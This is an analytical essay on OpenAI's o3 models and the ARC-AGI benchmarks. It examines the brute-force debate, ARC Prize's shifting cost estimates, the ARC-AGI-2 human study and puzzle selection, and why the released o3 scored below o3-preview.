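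A commenter in the LessWrong discussion made a similar point with board games. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, checked 200 million moves a second, and complaints that this was cheating didn't change the result. The same approach failed at Go, where the possibilities multiply much faster. The commenter thought ARC was closer to chess than to Go, and that scientific research might be even further from chess than Go is. If so, a method could do very well on ARC and be nearly useless for research.

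In an April thread on the social network X, Toby Ord (2025) criticised the amount of text o3 produced. He pointed out that the high-compute run had generated nearly as many words for each puzzle as the Encyclopaedia Britannica contains, while his ten-year-old could solve such a puzzle in about four minutes. Ord granted that the result was something, "but not how intelligence solves the puzzle".

Most of those words came from attempting the same task 1,024 times, so the comparison with an encyclopaedia exaggerates how much o3-preview needed to write. The low-compute run produced about 250,000 words per puzzle and solved three quarters of the puzzles. But Ord's point holds even for a single attempt, which ran to about 42,000 words, far more than any child writes or thinks about a small grid.

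Ord had made a more technical argument in January, at Forethought. He called exponentially rising cost the "characteristic signature" of brute force, because costs often rise like that when someone just repeats a basic approach. He compared o1's results with those of a paper, *Large Language Monkeys*. *Large Language Monkeys* ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution. Between about 20 and 80 percent, the scores rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts, much as o1's had.

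The shape of the curve can't show whether a model used brute force, and Ord didn't claim that it could. Sophisticated methods sometimes need exponentially more compute too. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force, since otherwise OpenAI probably wouldn't have taken so long to develop it.

Some of the critics' best evidence comes from Chollet. In a 2025 interview that Hanley and colleagues quote, he said that anyone could keep raising o1's ARC score logarithmically by adding compute, and that the same had been true of brute-force program search. He said that with the right set of operations, even "extremely crude" search could solve ARC "at human level". By that reasoning, a high ARC-AGI-1 score without a limit on compute can't show that a system reasons, so his case for o3 has to rest on something besides the score.

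### Why six samples matter

In the December post for ARC Prize, Chollet denied that the result came only from "brute force compute". The low-compute run is the best evidence for his view, because its score did not come from a large number of separate attempts.

o3-preview could still have done its bulk search inside each chain of thought, but it wrote too few tokens for that search to have been unguided. ARC Prize estimates that blind search needs to try more than 100 million programs per puzzle to beat the test. The low-compute run wrote about 335,000 tokens per puzzle and the high-compute run wrote 57 million, which is less than one token for each program. If the model was searching, its training had already led it to ignore nearly all of the possible rules.

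Mitchell had written on the social network Bluesky that solving the puzzles by "brute-force compute" defeated the purpose of the test. In her article, she similarly concluded that this wording was "not great", because the language model generates each chain of thought intelligently. She preferred "heuristic search", in which a good but imperfect guide determines what to try.

Mitchell explained the difference by comparing game programs. Deep Blue had no training. Its programmers gave it a formula for judging positions, and it searched an enormous number of them. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, relied on both training and search, using networks trained through self-play to decide which moves to consider. Mitchell grouped o1 and o3 with AlphaGo because they need a lot of compute in training and a fair amount for each answer.

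Mitchell changed the term but still objected that using 1,024 long samples per puzzle broke the assumption that a solver should use few resources. She also didn't regard heuristic search as proof of abstract reasoning. She wanted to know whether o3 could use the same concepts in altered puzzles and in other settings.

### Could compute have taken GPT-4 there?

Chollet made a stronger claim in the same post: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." If he is right, compute alone can't explain o3-preview's score. Ryan Greenblatt's system is the closest thing to a test of his claim, although it used GPT-4o, a later model in the same family.

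In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt describes asking the model for about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle, each an attempt to write the hidden rule as code. His system ran the programs on the worked examples and used the results to choose which programs' answers to submit. It solved 50 percent of the public evaluation set, compared with 9 percent when GPT-4o answered directly. On the semi-private set, a version with 2,048 programs scored 43 percent, and GPT-4o alone scored 5 percent.

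So more compute could greatly improve an older model's results, but Greenblatt also wrote prompts with examples of careful step-by-step reasoning, designed a special text layout for the grids, and had GPT-4o revise some of its failed programs. In a reply under the post on the Redwood Research blog, he said that the system would have been much worse without this work and wouldn't have worked at all without a model of about GPT-4o's quality.

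Another reply there gives a score of 26 percent on the public puzzles with 128 programs. Going from 128 to 8,000 is about six doublings, so each one added roughly 4 points. At that rate, reaching the 82.8 percent that o3-preview scored on the same puzzles with six samples would take eight more doublings, or about two million programs per puzzle. The real number would probably be higher, because gains tend to shrink as a score approaches its maximum, and it is possible that no number would be enough.

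There is some direct evidence of such a limit. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) tested large commercial models and smaller open ones on ARC puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 8 percent when it wrote one program per puzzle. A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, did better when it could write and revise about 6,000 programs. But the paper also notes that gains from search typically grow only logarithmically, and that the underlying model sets a ceiling on them. Sampling can only find programs that the model writes at least occasionally.

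Chollet's claim is more convincing for the method that OpenAI apparently used. Greenblatt's system needed only a few correct programs among thousands, because running the code exposed most of the bad ones. A majority vote has no such check, so if GPT-4o's most common answers to a puzzle are wrong, the vote will be wrong even after a million attempts. Its most common answer was probably wrong on a large majority of the puzzles, since it scored below 10% when answering directly.

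With six samples and no code to run, o3-preview scored 82.8 percent on the public puzzles, while GPT-4o scored 50 percent with 8,000 programs and an automatic check. The comparison is uneven, because o3-preview's samples were very long and OpenAI had trained it on ARC puzzles. Still, Chollet was right that adding compute to the older models had not produced anything like o3's results, though he overstated the point if he meant that compute could do little for them.

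### Whether o3 could check its rules

Pfister and Jud's argument depends on a solver being able to test each rule against the examples. Greenblatt's system could do this by running its programs, but o3-preview returned finished grids. Any rule in its chain of thought was in ordinary language, so nobody could run it on the examples.

Chollet saw this as a weakness. In his ARC Prize post he wrote that o3's natural-language programs could not "make contact with reality" through execution. A model had to judge their quality, and its judgement might fail on unfamiliar puzzles. ARC Prize had written in its September report on o1 that accuracy should keep rising with compute as long as the search has an external verifier, something outside the model that can recognise a correct answer. A majority vote has no such verifier, so if 600 samples share the same misunderstanding, their agreement counts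 as strong support for a wrong answer.

o3 could still check a rule by hand, as a person would. It could apply the rule to an example input in its chain of thought, write out the resulting grid, and compare it with the output in the prompt. It was certainly capable of testing its work when it had the tools. OpenAI's programming paper reports that o3 often wrote a slow brute-force program for a hard problem and used it to check the answers of its faster one. OpenAI's engineers had not designed this habit, which appeared during training. In those tests, though, o3 could run its code.

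Without code, the model uses tokens to check a rule. A typical puzzle has about three examples, and a median grid has about 90 cells. At one token per cell, writing out the outputs for all the examples takes about 300 tokens, so a sample of 56,000 tokens has room for fewer than 190 complete checks, even if the model does nothing else. If all three grids were the maximum size, it would have room for about 20. The model could save tokens by checking only part of each grid, since one wrong cell is enough to reject a rule. But every check depends on the model copying and counting correctly over long rows of digits.

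o3-preview could have tested at most dozens or perhaps a few hundred rules in a sample, while blind search would need to test millions. Pfister and Jud give no separate evidence for how o3 worked, and they explain its cost by quoting Chollet's guess about searching through program space. They show that ARC-AGI-1 allows massive trialling, which the 2020 winner confirms, but not that o3-preview solved the puzzles that way.

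Their warning about the test is still sound. A solver can easily notice a wrong rule by checking it against the worked examples, even by hand. A model that relies on such feedback could do worse on problems without it, even if it tries only a few rules.

### What each side means by brute force

Much of the disagreement remains even when people accept the same facts, because they use the term in different ways.

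| Source | What counts as brute force | Low-compute run, 6 samples | High-compute run, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | Search without an intelligent guide | No | No |
| Ord | Trying the most basic approach over and over | Hardly | Yes, for the extra 12 points |
| Pfister and Jud | Mass trial of combinations of ready-made operations | Not shown | Not shown |
| *MADIL* | The opposite of efficiency, including mass generation by a language model | Debatable | Yes |

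The verdicts in the table come from applying each definition to the evidence about the two runs, and the people who gave the definitions might not all agree with the verdicts. Pfister and Jud, for instance, think o3 fits their definition.

Readers of Greenblatt's post had argued about this six months before o3. One commenter at Redwood Research called sampling thousands of programs "fancier brute forcing", since people consider far fewer ideas. The reply was that the method was "very, very far off" real brute force, because random programs would never have worked so well, and that people differ from it "in degree rather than in kind". Another reader couldn't decide whether the sampling was brute force guided by habits learned in training or the sensible way for a machine to work, since a machine, unlike a person, can try thousands of ideas at once.

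o3-preview did not use brute force in the narrow sense, because its token counts are too low for unguided search. Its high-compute run was brute force in the broad sense almost by definition, but that tells us how much computing it used, not how the model found a rule. People who use the broad definition think the amount of computing matters in itself. *MADIL* describes efficiency as an important part of intelligence, and Mitchell wants limits on computing in future tests. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence treats efficient computing as optional, so by that standard the 1,024 samples count for little against o3-preview, and its training on ARC puzzles counts for more.

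## The cost per puzzle and its revisions

The published cost of the o3-preview runs has changed twice since December 2024, although nobody ran the model again. ARC Prize calculates the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by a price per million tokens. Because OpenAI never sold o3-preview, each published cost uses the price of another OpenAI model.

The token counts have not changed. The high-compute totals that Nathan Lambert noted in Interconnects on the day of the announcement are the ones that ARC Prize still lists. Multiplying the tokens per semi-private puzzle, 335,000 in the low-compute run and 57 million in the high-compute run, by each price gives:

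| Date | Price used | Per million tokens | Low-compute, per puzzle | High-compute, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

### Why ARC Prize changed the price

According to Interconnects, ARC Prize worked with OpenAI to get the first price estimates. The estimates match what OpenAI was charging for o1. ARC Prize published a cost only for the low-compute run, explaining at the time that OpenAI had not yet settled pricing for the high-compute version.

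Others estimated the high-compute cost by multiplying the low-compute cost by 172, the stated ratio of computing between the two runs. This works for the semi-private set, where it gives about $3,400 per puzzle. For the 400 public puzzles, Simon Willison multiplied the low-compute cost of $6,677 by 172 to get a total of $1,148,444. But the high-compute run used only 86 times as many tokens on the public set, which suggests a total of about $570,000, half of Willison's figure.

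The second estimate came on 24 March 2025, when ARC Prize (2025) listed the low-compute run at $200 per puzzle in its launch post for ARC-AGI-2. According to a note on the original results, the costs now used o1-pro's price until OpenAI announced one for o3. Ord explained in his April thread that the old estimate was a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o1-pro, a weaker model. ARC Prize thought the true cost of o3 was probably closer to o1-pro's.

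Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* then put the high-compute run at up to $30,000 per puzzle, compared with an earlier estimate of about $3,400. Ord also gave $30,000, multiplying a rounded $3,000 by ten. Calculating from the token count gives $34,200. Ord wrote that the price had gone up tenfold, but only the estimate had risen, since no customer had ever paid either price.

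In June 2025 OpenAI started selling o3-pro for $80 per million output tokens, 87 percent less than o1-pro, according to the announcement on its developer forum, *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025). ARC Prize switched to that price on 10 December 2025. It noted the change but did not explain why o3-pro was a better match than o3, which OpenAI had been selling since April. The choice is at least consistent with its earlier use of o1-pro's price, because o3-pro replaced o1-pro.

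The estimates are much lower at the released o3's prices. At the $40 per million tokens that OpenAI charged before June, the low-compute run costs about $13 per puzzle and the high-compute run $2,280. At the $8 it charged afterwards, they cost $2.70 and $456.

A good argument against multiplying o3-preview's token totals by either "pro" price is that this may charge for repeated attempts twice. OpenAI charged ten times as much per token for o1-pro as for o1, and since June 2025 it has charged ten times as much for o3-pro as for o3. If o1-pro votes among several parallel attempts, as Lambert understood, and OpenAI bills only for the answer it returns, the higher price has to cover the hidden attempts. But ARC Prize's totals for o3-preview already include the tokens from every sample.

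OpenAI has not published enough about the "pro" models to settle this. One developer who replied to the June announcement reported paying for 36 output tokens on a 26-token answer from o3-pro, which is too few to cover several full attempts, but a single trivial request is weak evidence. A price above o1's could also be right if o3's underlying model is bigger, since bigger models cost more to run per token. Lambert guessed that it was two to five times bigger than o1's. Even so, a tenfold increase looks too large, and the March figures are probably the least reliable of the three.

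### Figures that don't fit

ARC Prize's current table uses two different token prices. It lists the low-compute run on the public set at $66,772, or $167 per puzzle, which is ten times the December 2024 figure. That matches o1-pro's price of $600 per million tokens, while the other three rows use $80. At $80, the public run would cost about $8,900, or $22 per puzzle. The table therefore makes a public puzzle appear to cost six times as much as a semi-private one, even though o3-preview used fewer tokens on the public one. ARC Prize apparently missed this row when it updated the others.

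*ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the harder puzzles, gives the cost as $200 per puzzle for the low-compute run and $20,000 for the high-compute run. The $200 figure matches o1-pro's price, but the $20,000 figure would need a price of about $350 per million tokens, which ARC Prize has never used. This version of the paper is dated January 2026, a month after ARC Prize revised its own table to $26 and $4,560.

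### The $10,000 limit

The $10,000 limit applies to a whole run, and the high-compute run had always been far over it. Even at o1's price, its 100 semi-private puzzles cost $342,000. Ord read the limit as $10,000 per puzzle and thought the run had dropped off the leaderboard because its new cost exceeded that.

Whether the low-compute run met the limit depends on the price used and on which puzzles count. The original rule covered all 500 puzzles. ARC Prize's current policy applies the limit to a single run on the semi-private set.

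| Price per million tokens | 100 semi-private puzzles | All 500 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $2,010 | $8,670 |
| $600 | $20,100 | $86,700 |
| $80 | $2,680 | $11,560 |

The low-compute run met the original rule only at the first price. At o1-pro's price it met neither version of the rule, but ARC Prize kept it on the leaderboard chart at $200 per puzzle, next to a note that the chart showed only systems costing less than $10,000 to run. ARC Prize seems to have left its December decision to list the run unchanged.

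The low-compute run may have disappeared from the chart since then. Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize* preserves the labels from the ARC-AGI-1 chart of 19 March 2026, and they include neither o3-preview run. The labels don't show whether ARC Prize had removed the low-compute run or only hidden it in that view. In September 2026, nine months after the switch to o3-pro, the notes under ARC Prize's leaderboard still mentioned o1-pro pricing.

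### What a retail price measures

ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a model's public price, without estimating the company's costs or profit margin. Anyone can check this price, and it is what a customer would pay, but it is a poor measure of how much computing the model does.

In June 2025 OpenAI cut the released o3's output price from $40 to $8 per million tokens "for the very same model", as Willison (2025) put it. The model needed just as many tokens to solve a puzzle, but each solution now cost a fifth as much. OpenAI attributed the cut to improvements in the software that runs the model, so some of it probably came from real savings in computing. OpenAI may also have accepted a lower profit, and the prices don't show how much of the cut came from each.

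Comparing two models is harder still. Willison (2025) wrote in May that he wasn't sure how to compare o3 with o1-pro, which cost 15 times as much. OpenAI may charge more for a model because it takes more computing, because customers will pay more, or to limit demand. o3-preview is also hard to compare because nobody outside OpenAI knows how large it was or how efficiently OpenAI was running it in December 2024. Ord also noted that the price of o3 several months later isn't necessarily a good estimate of what o3-preview cost to run.

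Energy estimates based on price have the same weakness. In *OpenAI o3*, a December 2024 blog post, Babis divided a cost of $3,440 per high-compute puzzle by $1.49, his estimate of the hourly cost of owning and powering an Nvidia H100 processor. This gave about 2,300 processor-hours and 1,716 kilowatt-hours of electricity per puzzle, slightly more than the average European uses at home in a year. For the same run, this method gives about 17,000 kilowatt-hours at o1-pro's price and 2,300 at o3-pro's, even though the electricity used was the same.

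Even the lowest of these energy figures is probably too high, judging by the running times. A low-compute puzzle took 1.3 minutes. At $20 per puzzle, Babis's method implies that OpenAI used about 620 processors at once to make six attempts, or roughly a hundred per attempt. At $201, it implies more than 6,000. OpenAI's prices are much more likely to be well above the cost of the hardware, in which case dividing a price by a hardware cost overstates both the computing and the energy.

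### What ARC Prize paid people

In his December 2024 post, Chollet said people would solve the puzzles for about $5 per puzzle, using a few cents' worth of energy. He conceded that o3 wasn't economical yet but expected its costs to fall quickly.

Three months later, ARC Prize gave the human cost as $17 per puzzle. The figure came from its study for ARC-AGI-2, which paid people $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Only 70 percent of those who registered turned up, and ARC Prize had set the payments with attendance in mind. It estimated that the minimum was probably $2 to $5 per puzzle, but reported $17 because that was what it had spent.

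The study's published results roughly confirm the $17. Participants solved 8,277 test grids in 515 sessions, about 16 per session. Puzzles averaged 1.35 test grids, so participants solved about 12 puzzles in a typical session. Dividing the attendance fee by 12 and adding the $5 reward gives $15 to $18 per solved puzzle. Most of that is the fee for attending a 90-minute session in a conference room.

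The online workers in LeGris and colleagues' study were cheaper. They were paid $10 for five puzzles, which works out to a little over $3 per solved puzzle, within ARC Prize's estimated minimum. ARC Prize's March table nevertheless lists the $17 cost next to these workers' 64.2 percent score, so it combines one group's score with another group's pay.

With three prices for o3-preview and two for people, the comparison can come out very differently:

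| Price per million tokens | Low-compute run compared with a person at $5 | Compared with a person at $17 |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 4 times as expensive | 1.2 times |
| $600 | 40 times | 12 times |
| $80 | 5 times | 1.6 times |

These ratios slightly understate o3-preview's cost relative to a person's, because they divide its cost by the number of puzzles it tried, while the $17 is close to the cost of a correct answer. At $80 per million tokens, the low-compute run cost about $35 per solved puzzle, roughly twice the cost of a person in the study. The high-compute run cost at least 200 times as much per puzzle as a person at $17, whichever of the three prices is used.

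At the current price, the high-compute run on the semi-private set cost about $453,000 more than the low-compute run and solved about twelve more puzzles, so each additional puzzle cost roughly $38,000.

### Reporting cost with every score

ARC Prize responded to the o3-preview runs by requiring a measure of efficiency, such as cost, alongside reported scores. The December 2024 post that introduced this rule gave no dollar cost for its headline result of 87.5 percent, but it did give the number of tokens and the amount of compute relative to the lower-compute run, which was 172 times as much. ARC Prize called cost a "solid starting point" and left open whether another measure would be better.

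ARC Prize applied the rule to all its reporting when it launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, and it redesigned the leaderboard as a chart of score against cost. It chose to measure cost in dollars so that AI systems and people could be compared directly. The rule also follows from ARC Prize's view that intelligence depends on both whether a system finds an answer and how efficiently it does so.

In mid-2025, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* argued more bluntly that developers can "buy" accuracy with more computing, so scores without costs are "marketing, not science". *ARC Prize 2025* follows this rule, reporting a winning score of 24 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle.

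The rule works best for models that people can buy. The cost of an unreleased model like o3-preview depends on a guess about its price, and a wrong guess can change what the chart appears to show. In January 2025, Ord thought o3 did better than the trend of the o1 models. He became less impressed after the March revision raised the cost of the low-compute run from $20 to $200 per puzzle. He then saw it as barely above that trend and wrote that training on ARC puzzles could easily explain the difference.

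At the current $26 per puzzle, the low-compute run is most of the way back to its original position on the chart, and the revised chart no longer supports his change of mind. Estimates of how much cheaper later models have become, including a claimed 390-fold gain in efficiency, also depend on which price is used. Token and sample counts are a more stable record of what o3-preview did, although they don't measure how much computing went into each token.

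## The harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles

On 24 March 2025, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, in a post that also raised its cost estimate. Chollet and his colleagues had begun work on the new test in late 2021, three years before o3, but wrote some of the puzzles after studying where reasoning models went wrong.

### What ARC Prize removed and added

According to the paper *ARC-AGI-2*, the entries in the 2020 competition together solved 49 percent of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, far more than the winner alone, and mostly by brute-force program search. ARC Prize removed all of those puzzles from the new evaluation sets because it judged that solving them revealed little about reasoning.

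The public, semi-private and private evaluation sets now have 120 puzzles each. ARC Prize sorted the puzzles so that people's average accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between the sets, a balance that ARC-AGI-1 lacked.

The new puzzles generally have larger grids, more objects and more rules. ARC Prize found that reasoning models could consistently discover and apply the rules when a puzzle had only one or very few for the whole grid, but struggled when rules interacted. In one new puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects, and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. In another, the position of each object depends on where the previous one went.

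In other puzzles, the rule depends on context. The solver might have to stack shapes on the left or right side of the grid, depending on the colour of each shape's outline. ARC Prize found that models tended to fixate on surface patterns in such puzzles and miss the principle behind the choice.

The last kind has symbols whose meaning the solver must work out from the puzzle itself. In puzzle e3721c99, which is in the public evaluation set, coloured rectangles with holes in them act as a key. Each other shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. Here is a much smaller invented version, in which 0 is the background and the solver has to recolour the shapes made of 5s:

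```
Key       1 1 1        2 2 2 2 2
          1 0 1        2 0 2 0 2
          1 1 1        2 2 2 2 2

Shapes    5 5 5 5      5 5 5 0 0
          5 0 0 5      5 0 5 5 5
          5 5 5 5      5 5 5 0 5
                       0 0 5 5 5
```

The left shape has one hole, so it becomes colour 1, and the right shape has two, so it becomes colour 2. A solver that counted empty cells instead of holes would get the left shape wrong, because its single hole is two cells wide. On puzzles of this kind, ARC Prize found that models checked for symmetry, tried mirroring, and even identified which elements were connected, but did not treat the symbols as standing for something else.

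### The human study

ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, in sessions held mostly in San Diego between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants worked alone at computers and spent a median of 2.3 minutes on each test grid. None of the background factors recorded for everyone, including programming and mathematical experience, clearly predicted how well they did.

A puzzle could enter the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. ARC Prize has published several averages for how often people succeeded:

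| What the average covers | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The figure at launch, in March 2025 | 60% |
| All attempts at test grids, including puzzles later dropped | 62% |
| Attempts at test grids in the selected puzzles | 66% |
| The selected puzzles, counted by puzzle | 75% |

The launch figure is probably an early count, since testing continued for two more months. All four figures may understate what people can do with more time. ARC Prize counted any view of more than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who glanced at a hard puzzle and skipped it was recorded as failing it. Skipping made sense because participants had 90 minutes per session and earned a bonus for each solution.

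ARC Prize also gives a "human panel" score of 100 percent. The score is 100 percent because ARC Prize had thrown out every puzzle that fewer than two people solved. The participants were members of the public, not ten experts as The Decoder described them, and no fixed panel took the whole test. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, Greg Kamradt explained that the combined answers of five to ten people would cover all the puzzles.

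Greg Colbourn objected to this comparison in the comments on a forum post by Bouchard (2025), *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. He argued that 100 percent was the combined score of 400 people, and that a fair comparison would pool the answers of many AI models into an "AI panel". He is right that one model's score should not be compared with 100 percent, and the human average of 60 to 66 percent is the better comparison.

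Requiring only two solvers also means that a puzzle most people would fail can pass fairly easily. ARC Prize's summary of *ARC-AGI-2* gives nine or ten participants per puzzle, but that figure seems to come from dividing 13,405 attempts at test grids by 1,417 puzzles. Some puzzles have more than one test grid, so the average grid got only about seven attempts. If seven people try a puzzle that one person in five can solve, at least two will succeed 42 percent of the time.

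*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on LessWrong, questions how much confidence such a bar can give. If people had been able to solve every puzzle ARC Prize wrote, that would be good evidence that the puzzles were sound. Testing the puzzles and then dropping those that failed gives weaker evidence. The post also suggests that some puzzles may have several valid answers. ARC Prize acknowledges that it made some ambiguous on purpose, which is one reason solvers get two guesses.

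### Estimated and measured scores

o3-preview has only estimated scores on ARC-AGI-2. The measured scores belong to the released o3 and to o3-pro.

| Model | Setting | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | Low compute | about 4% | Estimate, March 2025 |
| o3-preview | Very high compute | perhaps 15–20% | Estimate, March 2025 |
| Released o3 | Low effort | 1.9% | Measured, April 2025 |
| Released o3 | Medium effort | 2.9% | Measured, April 2025 |
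| Released o3 | High effort | 6.5% | Measured, by June 2025 |
| o3-pro | High effort | 4.9% | Measured, June 2025 |

ARC Prize based the estimates on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles carried over into the new set. It did not publish the number of these puzzles or how it used them to estimate a score for the whole test. The carried-over puzzles also predate the study of reasoning models' failures, so if the new puzzles are harder, the estimates are too high. The range of 15 to 20 percent is especially uncertain, since ARC Prize wrote only that o3 would "potentially" reach it, at thousands of dollars per puzzle.

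ARC Prize apparently never ran o3-preview on the full ARC-AGI-2 test. At launch, it looked forward to testing the production version, but that turned out to be a different model. In 2026, ARC Prize's leaderboard still had a note below it for an ARC-AGI-2 score estimated from partial testing.

The released o3's measured scores are very low. On 120 puzzles, 1.9 and 2.9 percent amount to about 2 and 3.5 puzzles, with a fraction because some puzzles have several test grids. Chollet and his colleagues don't treat scores below 5 percent as meaningful. The brute-force program that won in 2020 scored 1.6 percent on the same set, too close to o3's medium score to distinguish the two.

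In April, ARC Prize got answers from o3 at high effort to only 15 of the 120 puzzles before the model failed to respond or timed out. Only one answer was right, or about 6 percent, and ARC Prize warned against using the figure. By June, it listed o3 at high effort at 6.5 percent. The 95 percent Wilson interval for that score runs from 3 to 12 percent, so the gap between it and o3-pro's 4.9 percent could be due to chance.

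In ARC Prize's December 2024 post, Chollet forecast that o3 might score under 30 percent even at high compute. That seems to hold, since every figure in the table is well below 30. But he was writing about o3-preview, and the only check for that model is another estimate from his own organisation. He also forecast that a smart person would score over 95 percent. The human study didn't test this, because a typical session covered only about 26 test grids and the published averages include all participants.

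### Whether the fall shows a limit on adapting

The fairest way to measure the drop in scores is to test one model on both versions. The released o3 on medium effort scored 53 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2. News reports instead compared o3-preview's measured 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1 with its estimated 4 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize takes the low scores as a sign that o3 has a limited ability to adapt to new problems. In its launch post it said o3-preview had gone from "zero to one" in fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. In its view, ARC-AGI-1 could detect whether a system had this ability at all, and ARC-AGI-2 could measure how much. Three months later it argued that the uniformly poor results from every major laboratory strongly suggested that the models shared limitations. Bouchard went further and called o3's score clear evidence that the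 best models were far below human-level general intelligence.

The difficulty is that ARC Prize wrote some of the puzzles around those models' weaknesses. Choosing puzzles that a model fails will lower its score even if the model hasn't changed and the new puzzles are no harder for anyone else. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of solving each of 40 puzzles and a 10 percent chance of solving each of another 60:

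```
                         Puzzles    Expected to be solved    Score
Whole pool               100        36 + 6  = 42             42%
Kept after one failure    58        3.6 + 5.4 = 9            16%
```

A test-maker runs the model once and keeps the 58 or so puzzles it fails, about 4 from the first group and 54 from the second. On a second run, the same model scores about 16 percent on these puzzles. Another model or a person who also scored 42 percent on the whole pool, but whose strengths and weaknesses were unrelated to the first model's, would still score 42 percent on them. Selection alone would create a 26-point gap between equally good solvers.

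It isn't clear how far ARC Prize went in this direction. The description of a launch-day podcast with Chollet and Knoop, *ARC Prize v2 Launch! (Francois Chollet and Mike Knoop)* (2025), calls the puzzles "adversarially selected so that frontier reasoning models can't solve them". The selection process in the *ARC-AGI-2* paper filters puzzles by human results and removes near-duplicates, but it has no step that selects puzzles because those models fail them. The only puzzles that ARC Prize reports removing because machines had solved them are those from 2020. Writing puzzles around known weaknesses has a similar effect to the filter in the example, but probably a weaker one, since the author can't be sure in advance that a model will fail.

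There is also evidence that selection against o3 can't be the whole explanation. The ARChitects' system, which won the 2024 Kaggle competition, was specially trained on ARC puzzles and was not one of the commercial reasoning models that ARC Prize had set out to challenge. Its score fell from 56 percent on the ARC-AGI-1 semi-private set to 2.5 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 one, as steep a drop as o3's. The released version of o3 also came out after the puzzles were finished. If the puzzles were harder only because of quirks in particular older models, the new model's score should have fallen less.

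A more general explanation is that the puzzles are harder, including for people. ARC Prize promised "the same relative ease for humans", but the *ARC-AGI-2* paper says that people could solve many of the old puzzles almost instantly, while all the new ones take deliberate thought. The crowd workers on ARC-AGI-1 averaged 60.2 percent after two attempts, about the same as the participants in the new study. But the new participants were better paid, so similar averages don't show that the two sets are equally hard.

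David Mathers, another commenter on Bouchard's post, has a PhD from Oxford but couldn't solve puzzle e3721c99 in a few minutes. He pointed out that he was still a general intelligence. Bouchard, who had written that even a child could do one of these puzzles in a few minutes, then tried it and missed one of the rules. One puzzle is limited evidence, but Mathers's experience is a good reason not to treat every failure as proof that a system can't reason.

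The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are harder for people too, but that doesn't explain a gap as large as 60 percent to 3. Some of the gap may come from errors that build up over several steps. If a model got each rule right 53 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would solve only 4 percent of puzzles that needed five rules. A person who got each rule right 90 percent of the time would solve 59 percent. These rates are invented, and the rules in real puzzles interact, but the example shows how a model that is moderately weak on single rules can fail almost every puzzle that combines them, without lacking any particular ability.

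ARC Prize's conclusion is therefore partly right. o3's success on ARC-AGI-1 did not carry over to puzzles that most of the study's participants could solve, and the way the puzzles were selected doesn't account for that. But o3 scored 3 percent on puzzles chosen partly because they were hard for such models, so the score doesn't indicate how often it would fail on new problems in general. The scores also don't show whether a model misunderstood the rule or understood it and miscopied a cell. Kamradt noted that the larger grids require more precision.

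## The released o3 and the question of training on ARC puzzles

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and ARC Prize published its test of the model six days later. The released o3 did much worse on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles than o3-preview had four months earlier. On the semi-private set, it scored 41 percent at low effort and 53 percent at medium effort, compared with 75.7 percent for o3-preview's low-compute run. The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers.

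The medium score is a little too low, because o3 returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. If o3 had solved those seven at the same rate as the rest, it would have scored 57 percent. Solving all seven would have raised its score to only 60 percent.

At high effort, so many answers failed to come back that ARC Prize gave no score in April. By June it had one, along with a score for o3-pro, the more expensive version that OpenAI had just started selling:

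| Model | Effort | Score on the semi-private set | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released o3 | Low | 41% | April 2025 |
| Released o3 | Medium | 53% | April 2025 |
| Released o3 | High | 60.8% | June 2025 |
| o3-pro | High | 59.3% | June 2025 |

According to ARC Prize, o3-pro did no better than o3, although it cost about eight times as much per puzzle ($4.16 versus $0.50). Epoch AI's *o3-pro*, a page from a research group that tracks AI models, lists the same results as 59 percent for o3-pro and 61 percent for o3. The gap, 1.5 points before rounding, could easily be due to chance on a test of 100 puzzles.

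The gap between the released o3 and o3-preview is harder to put down to chance. It was 23 points at medium effort, more than three standard errors, and 15 points at high effort, a little over two. Both models were tested on the same hundred puzzles, which makes a real difference more likely.

### Why 82 percent at high effort is not a score

In the April test, o3 at high effort answered 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82 percent of those answers were right. Because that percentage leaves out the 63 puzzles it didn't answer, it doesn't show that the released model was better than o3-preview's low-compute run. ARC Prize published the figure for transparency and asked people not to report it.

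The 37 puzzles were not a random selection. ARC Prize's testing software sent each puzzle as a single request and waited for the complete answer. If the model took too long, the connection timed out and ARC Prize got nothing. o3 tended to reason longer on puzzles it got wrong, so the timeouts mostly removed hard puzzles. ARC Prize found that faster answers were more often right, and that models using less compute were also less likely to solve the missing puzzles.

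The June scores give a rough idea of the size of this bias. They include o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o3 and that had the same problem:

| Model at high effort | Answers returned in April | Correct among those | Score on all 100 in June | Implied success on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released o3 | 37 | 82% | 60.8% | about 48% |
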